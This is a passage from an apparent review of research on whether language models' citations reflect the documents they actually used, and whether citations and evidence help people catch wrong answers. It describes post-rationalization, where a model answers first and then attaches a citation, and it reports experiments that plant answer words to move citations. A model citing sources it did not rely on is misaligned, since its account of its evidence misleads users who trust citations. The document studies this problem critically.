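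A model may have used a document that it didn't cite. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, a model's answer depended on the first document even when the model couldn't name the bridge entity that document described. Buchmann and Gurevych ranked paragraphs by the model's attention while it wrote the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, two such rankings recalled 71.1% and 72.7% of the evidence, compared with 54.3% for the model's own citations.

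The comparison favours attention, though, because the rankings always return one paragraph more than the question needs, so they never return too few. The researchers also used MuSiQue training examples to choose or weight the attention heads. For Qwen3-32B, the same two methods recalled 67.2% and 70.5%, less than the 76.1% recalled by the model's own citations.

Buchmann and Gurevych found that models' citations had higher recall on MuSiQue questions they could answer without any paragraphs than on questions they could not. They had expected the opposite, since a model that already knows the answer would depend less on the text. The questions a model can answer from memory may simply be easier, or knowing the whole chain may help it recognize the paragraphs that belong to it.

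### Planting words from the answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for cases in which a model produces an answer without regard to the documents and then attaches one that seems to support it. They suspected that models find this support in shallow ways, such as by matching words, and designed an experiment to look for it. An experimenter

1. gives the model a question and some documents, and records its answer and citations,
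2. copies a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it,
3. asks the question again and checks whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase adds no facts to the document, so a model that cites the sources of its statements should have no reason to cite it.

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from 2024 that Cohere had trained specifically to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions answerable from Wikipedia. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it.

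Wallat and colleagues interpret the last figure to mean that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The figure measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also appears to exclude cases where the phrase did not reappear in the second answer. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, so it would have attracted a citation in roughly 36% to 40% of all the questions tested.

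Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model from 2024. They had the model end every sentence with exactly one citation, and the text they planted was the longest run of four consecutive words in a sentence, measured in letters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage on Ledger was still available.

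Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, in which they made the same change to the documents without planting any words. The effect of planting is

effect = share citing the altered document with the words − share citing it without them.

For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the second share must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original text, and the researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. The control matters much more for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, all 69 such documents were cited somewhere in the answer without the planted words, and 58 were cited with them, so those 58 citations are not evidence that the planted words had an effect.

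The main results, for relevant but uncited documents, were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The control subtracts nothing in this condition, so it does not explain the gap between Wallat and colleagues' 57% and the 14% here. The two studies used different models, prompts, planted phrases and scoring rules, any of which could explain it. The low rate on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia, suggests that the type of text matters too.

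The researchers then tested three search agents from 2025 that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers but did not reward citing the right source. The table shows how often each model followed the planted words, in percent.

| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
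| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions, compared with 30% for the original model.

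### What a moved citation proves

The Joker example shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words. The cartoon summary did not mention Heath Ledger before the change, and it still does not mention *The Dark Knight*. A citation chosen this way is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

But a moved citation does not show that the original one was unfaithful. The model may well have cited the passage on Ledger the first time because it read the answer there. The result also does not show that the model answered from memory, which is part of what post-rationalization means. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based datasets, but their experiment measures how easily citations move, and the rate of unfaithful citations could be quite different.

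The researchers acknowledge that the model might simply be following instructions when it cites the altered passage. It was told to answer from the passages, and after the planting the altered one does contain words from the claim. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

The experiment also depends on the model working the same way before and after the change. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that testing it would require looking inside the model. Though they did not run it, they suggest a more direct test, which is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. A model that relied on that document should then give a different answer or use another source.

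These experiments also provide little evidence about multi-hop questions. Most questions in Natural Questions need only one passage, and those in QAMPARI ask for lists of answers. Khan and Bhuyan's rule of one citation per sentence prevents a model from citing both sources for a sentence that combines two facts. A multi-hop version could plant the name of the bridge entity in an irrelevant paragraph and check whether the model cites that paragraph for the first step.

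van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did look inside a model, the 2024 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gives the answer and once with a similar document about something else. The model usually wrote a citation only in the first case. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them controlled the decision to cite.

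They measured this decision just after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. Let D be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. When they copied values from the run with the supporting document into the other run, the effect was

effect = (D after copying − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the supporting document − D with the irrelevant document).

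An effect of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the tendency to cite.

Much of the effect came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but the model's internal values for that word depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying those values was enough to turn citing on or off. The values at the end of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that whether the model cites may depend on a process that matches names between the document and the question, separate from the process that finds the answer.

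The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model finds the answer, so they can't tell whether the two processes are separate. Matching "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document is also a sensible way to find the country's capital. Since the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, the comparison was most likely to reveal a difference in names. A document about Uganda that doesn't give its capital would have been a better control.

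Matching names with the question also can't fully explain which documents models cite on multi-hop questions. The first document in a chain often shares a name with the question, so a model that relied only on such matches should cite it often. But Buchmann and Gurevych found that models tend to omit the early documents and cite the one with the answer. Matching the words of the answer, as in the planting experiments, fits that pattern better.

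### Comparing cited passages with influential ones

Yan and colleagues compared the passages that a model cites with the ones that affect its answer. Their method, OmniTrace, works with text, images, audio and video. For each sentence of an answer, it adds up the attention that the model's later layers gave to each passage as the model wrote the sentence, and ranks the passages by the total.

Attention alone doesn't show what a model used, so the researchers tested the rankings by hiding passages. They kept the model's original answer fixed, replaced some passages with blank tokens, and measured how much less probable the answer became. To allow for the damage that any missing text causes, they subtracted the average effect of hiding random passages:

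lift = drop with selected passages hidden − average drop with the same number of random passages hidden.

This measure can detect an effect even when the model gives the same answer. It also counts effects on the answer's wording, which may have nothing to do with the facts.

The document experiment used 400 questions, each with 15 passages and images from a long document. About 19% of these are gold evidence, or nearly three per question, although the questions don't necessarily require a chain of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited at least one valid source in 82% of its answers. In those answers, hiding OmniTrace's top passages had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of passages that the model had cited.

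Hiding the cited passages still did more damage than hiding random ones, so the model had cited material that influenced its answer, but it had missed some of the most influential material. Its citations also matched the human markings less well than OmniTrace's selections did, with an F1 of 0.22 compared with 0.48.

The 1.7 figure does not hold for other models. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, from 2026, hiding the passages the model cited had a larger effect than hiding those OmniTrace picked. Yan and colleagues conclude that how far a citation can be trusted depends on the model and the type of material. They found that OmniTrace's ordinary settings work poorly with MiniCPM-o on documents, so the reversal probably reflects OmniTrace's weak ranking at least as much as the model's good citations.

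The same experiments give another reason to keep gold evidence separate from the evidence a model uses. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the researchers also hid each passage in turn and ranked the passages by the effect. Hiding the top passages in this ranking did slightly more damage than hiding OmniTrace's top passages, with a lift of 0.368 against 0.351. But the ranking matched the human markings less closely. The probability that it placed a gold item above another item was 0.721, against 0.829 for OmniTrace. DeYoung and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ERASER.

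Asking for citations can also change the answers. When Yan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite its evidence, its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. MiniCPM-o 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on the same questions. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model reaches its answer in the same way when it has to give citations as when it doesn't.

### Citations on HotpotQA

van Dort and Heuss also tested Llama-3.1-8B on 6,808 HotpotQA questions. The model cited exactly the required documents for only 0.1% of them. When the researchers strengthened the components that they had linked to citing, the rate rose to 2.4%, and the share of correct answers rose too, from 55% to 64% at their best setting.

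The 0.1% probably reflects the format more than the model's ability to identify evidence. The researchers note that some responses used phrases such as "from Document 1", which their scoring did not count. When given worked examples of the format, the same model recalled 54.3% of the evidence for its correct answers on MuSiQue, which is supposed to be the harder dataset.

Changing a model's instructions can also improve its answers while making its choice of evidence worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's instructions by learning from its past attempts. The researchers applied it to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which had to answer HotpotQA questions and name the supporting sentences. When the method learned only from how the model had reached its answers, answer F1 rose but supporting-fact F1 fell. The researchers then changed the method to consider both.

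Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, set out to measure answers, citations and influence separately on HotpotQA. For each question, their system retrieves ten passages from a pool of 509,300 built from the dataset's paragraphs. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters, then writes an answer and cites up to two passages. On the 7,405 development questions, 53.53% of the answers were correct, and the average F1 between the cited titles and the gold titles was 71.55%.

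Faizan and Alharthi call this second score citation fidelity, but it measures agreement with the gold list, not whether the model used the documents. It is also an easier test than supporting-fact F1. The model only has to name the right articles, and it can't lose much precision by citing too many because the limit of two citations matches the number of gold articles in HotpotQA.

They take the 18-point gap as a sign that the model often cites the right documents even when its answer is wrong. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a citation list with one of the two gold titles gets partial credit and answers don't. Still, the averages support a weaker claim, that the model must have cited at least one right document for many of the questions it got wrong. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, the wrong answers would need an average citation score of about 39%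 to bring the overall citation score to 71.55%.

To measure influence, the researchers remove one retrieved document at a time, run the model again and compare the outputs:

influence = 0.8 × change in the words of the answer + 0.2 × change in the set of citations.

Each change runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The researchers did not measure these changes for the full set, since that would have taken 11 runs per question. They report one example, which asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two gold documents. The researchers labeled only one of the cited documents as influential, along with seven of the eight uncited ones.

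Faizan and Alharthi present this as striking evidence that citations can misreport what a model used, but the cited document with "weak" influence still had a high influence score. The average for the ten documents was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so removing almost any of them changed nearly everything the measure covers. Since no document can score above 1, none of the ten can have scored below about 0.65. The cited document was labelled "weak" because the threshold is normally the median of the ten scores, so a document can fall below it by having slightly less influence than the rest.

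The citations must also have changed almost completely, because the influence score could not have exceeded 0.8 if only the words of the answer had changed. It is unclear why removing an irrelevant document would make a model drop both of the correct citations it had just given. A small model may be that unstable, or the numbering of the documents may have shifted after each removal. Whatever the reason, nearly every document is rated as highly influential, so the measure can't be used to identify which ones supplied the facts.

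Rewording could explain the rest. A model that first writes "both were American" and then "yes, they share the same nationality" has changed most of its words without changing its answer. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited passages about other American filmmakers helped stabilize the answer, but they don't report whether it ever changed from yes to no. They prove that a change in wording reflects a change in the model's probabilities, provided the model was confident about each word. This rules out pure chance, but the probabilities would also change if the model only reworded its answer.

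A more informative version would count only changes in the substance of the answer and use questions the model can't answer without documents. Ed Wood is a well-known American director, so even a small model may have known half of this answer before seeing any of the ten passages.

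## Whether supporting sentences help people judge answers

A list of supporting sentences is meant for people, so it should help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Supporting-fact F1 doesn't measure whether it does, so researchers have to show people the sentences and record how they judge the answers.

### A user study on HotpotQA

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, ran such a study with 40 participants in four groups. Everyone saw the same 25 HotpotQA questions, but each group got its answers and supporting sentences from a different source. The sources were the standard reader by Qi and colleagues, the two variants meant to tie the answer more closely to the supporting sentences (Select and Forget, and the coupling regularizer), and the gold annotation. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, how confident they were, and whether the sentences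 had helped them decide. The researchers dropped 12.1% of the responses because the participant already knew the answer or took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes.

Compared with the standard reader, the share of correct judgements was 10.79 points higher with the regularizer and 9.17 points higher with Select and Forget. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers as right. As a share of all judgements, these mistakes fell by 6.43 points with the regularizer and 9.25 with Select and Forget. (With the gold annotation they were impossible, since every answer was right.)

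The researchers also measured overestimation, the share of answers that participants accepted minus the share that were right. It was 2.93% for the standard reader, 0.87% for the regularizer and −6.40% for Select and Forget. Together, these figures imply that participants rejected about 4.4 points fewer right answers with the regularizer, and that nearly all of the improvement with Select and Forget came from rejecting more wrong answers.

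These gains are large, but each group had only about ten people, and the researchers report no significance tests. Each reader also made its own mistakes, so one group may have seen more obvious errors than another. The regularizer tends to produce longer lists, so its group may have benefited simply from having more text.

### Comparing automatic scores with human judgements

Schuff and colleagues then looked for automatic scores that predict how well people do. They ranked the three readers by each automatic score and by each human measure, and noted where two rankings were identical or exactly reversed. The table shows some of these rankings, where 1 is best.

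| Reader | Joint F1 | FARM | LocA | Supporting-fact recall | Correct judgements | Fewest wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Select and Forget | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Regularizer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The higher a reader's joint F1, the less often people judged its answers correctly. FARM, which tests whether answers change when the listed sentences are deleted, and LocA, which tests whether the answer is inside the list, both matched the ranking by how often people accepted wrong answers. The researchers conclude that F1 is not suited to measuring how well a system explains itself and that their own scores predict human behaviour better.

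Three readers are too few to support this conclusion. They can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would produce identical or reversed rankings a third of the time. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with 10 human measures, and 62 of the 190 pairs (33%) were identical or reversed, about as many as expected by chance. Supporting-fact recall, an ordinary score, matched the ranking by correct judgements, while LocA and the version of FARM in the table did not. The researchers also designed two of the three readers for tighter coupling, which is what FARM and LocA measure. If people did better with those two readers for any reason, such as longer lists, the new scores would look good.

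The 2022 follow-up by Schuff and colleagues evaluated ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones. Seventy-five crowd workers, five per system, each rated 25 answers and their explanations. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5 (on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). For joint F1, the correlations fell from moderately positive among early submissions to negative among some later ones. The researchers attribute this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. That is plausible, but the ten systems were spread over several years, so each correlation in the trend is based on very few of them.

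Workers did not find the gold annotation especially usable either. They gave it a usability score of 0.83, lower than seven of the real systems and slightly lower than an artificial system that gave the right answer and listed every sentence in all ten paragraphs (0.86). With five raters per system, the small differences mean little. Still, the scores do not suggest that matching the gold list makes an explanation more pleasant to use.

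These ratings are opinions, and people are not very good at telling whether an explanation has helped them. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked participants whether a system's responses had helped them decide if its answers were right. Half of those who got only the answer said yes, compared with at least 80% in every other group, although some of those other groups judged the answers much more accurately than others.

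### Evidence passages and error detection

González and colleagues mainly measured how well people detect errors. In their study, 525 crowd workers each judged 40 answers to real Google queries, and half of the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some workers heard the system's responses, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them. The table shows the percentage of answers that workers judged correctly.

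| Given with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.2 | not tested |
| The system's confidence | 68.1 | not tested |
| Confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Confidence and a human-written summary | 71.3 | not tested |

Evidence clearly helped. A single spoken sentence added 7.5 points to what people achieved with the confidence figure alone. A whole passage worked well on screen but not when spoken, probably because listeners can't skip or reread. (An earlier test in *QED* (2020) instead highlighted phrases in the question and passage that refer to the same thing, which González and colleagues say improved accuracy only marginally.)

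Even so, people who read the whole passage accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only the confidence figure. In 60% to 65% of the mistakes, the evidence sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and gave a sentence saying only that he was a Portuguese priest and friar.

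Another 30% to 35% involved words shared by the question and the evidence. In one example, the system was asked how many teams are in baseball's National League and answered 30. Its evidence was a sentence about the 30 teams that play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many participants accepted 30 even though the evidence included the correct number. People evidently use word matching as a shortcut, much as question-answering systems do.

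The experiment somewhat favoured evidence, because the researchers removed questions where the system was right but its evidence didn't show that the answer was correct. The questions also came from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer them.

### Evidence the system did not need

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested people on HotpotQA questions that require information from two paragraphs. One question asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" from a paragraph about the film, but a reader can't tell that this is wrong without knowing that Vikander is Swedish.

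The researchers used only questions on which their model gave the same answer with and without the second paragraph. They showed each of 95 participants ten answers, three of them wrong, along with either the answer paragraph alone or both paragraphs. Participants accepted 61% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer paragraph alone and 47% when they saw both. They accepted right answers about equally often in both cases.

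The second paragraph therefore helped people catch errors even though it made no difference to the model's answer. It would be misleading as an account of how the model reached that answer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that such background need not be faithful to the model's reasoning, but argue that it can still help people check an answer.

A third group saw both paragraphs with the gold supporting facts highlighted, which is close to a direct test of HotpotQA's labels. They accepted 46% of the wrong answers, almost the same as without highlighting, so pointing out the right sentences did not make people much more critical. Each group judged only about 70 wrong answers, however, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

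When the fourth group got an irrelevant second paragraph, they accepted only 74% of the right answers, compared with 93% when the paragraph was relevant. A list that includes the wrong sentences can therefore make people reject right answers. Participants also seemed more confident in their wrong judgements when they had the relevant background (3.89 against 3.55 out of 5), though this result (p = 0.03) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01.

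*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared source passages with explanations written by a language model. The 162 participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and on average 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

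| Material | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly, % | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 91 | 26 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 84 | 19 |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 98 | 60 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Participants shown an explanation accepted almost every answer, including most of the wrong ones. Those shown paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The paragraphs came from a simple word search that used the finished answer, so they did not show which text the AI system had relied on. They still helped because participants could compare the answer with what the article said.

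The explanations were one-sided by design, and more balanced ones might do less harm. But *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT's explanations of whether a claim is true. When the explanation was right, people judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 79% for people given retrieved passages. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 54% with passages and 49% with no help.

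In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers nearly 25% faster when highlights marked the facts a model's written reasoning referred to, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

### Citations and trust

Citations can raise people's trust in an answer even when they don't help people judge it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were either valid, meaning that a web search for the answer had returned them, or random links from other people's questions.

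Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so it was only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The researchers say that even random citations increased trust, but the published figures don't show that this difference is more than chance. Their analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

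Participants checked citations for only 9.77% of the answers that had them, even though holding the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Participants also trusted answers less when they checked the citations, but checking may not be the cause, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

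In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Invented links may have looked more relevant than Ding and colleagues' random ones, which could explain why people did not trust them less.

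Neither experiment tested whether citations made people better at spotting wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people given sources relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though according to the paper, junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't have this effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes similar research in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but still relied on some wrong ones.

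Few people check the references that chatbots provide. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several commercial chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT's users did so most often, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

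Buchmann and Gurevych found that on multi-hop questions, language models often fail to cite the paragraphs that lead to the answer, so even people who open a citation may not find what they need. Goyal and colleagues' first group was in a similar position. They had only the answer paragraph and accepted most of the wrong answers.
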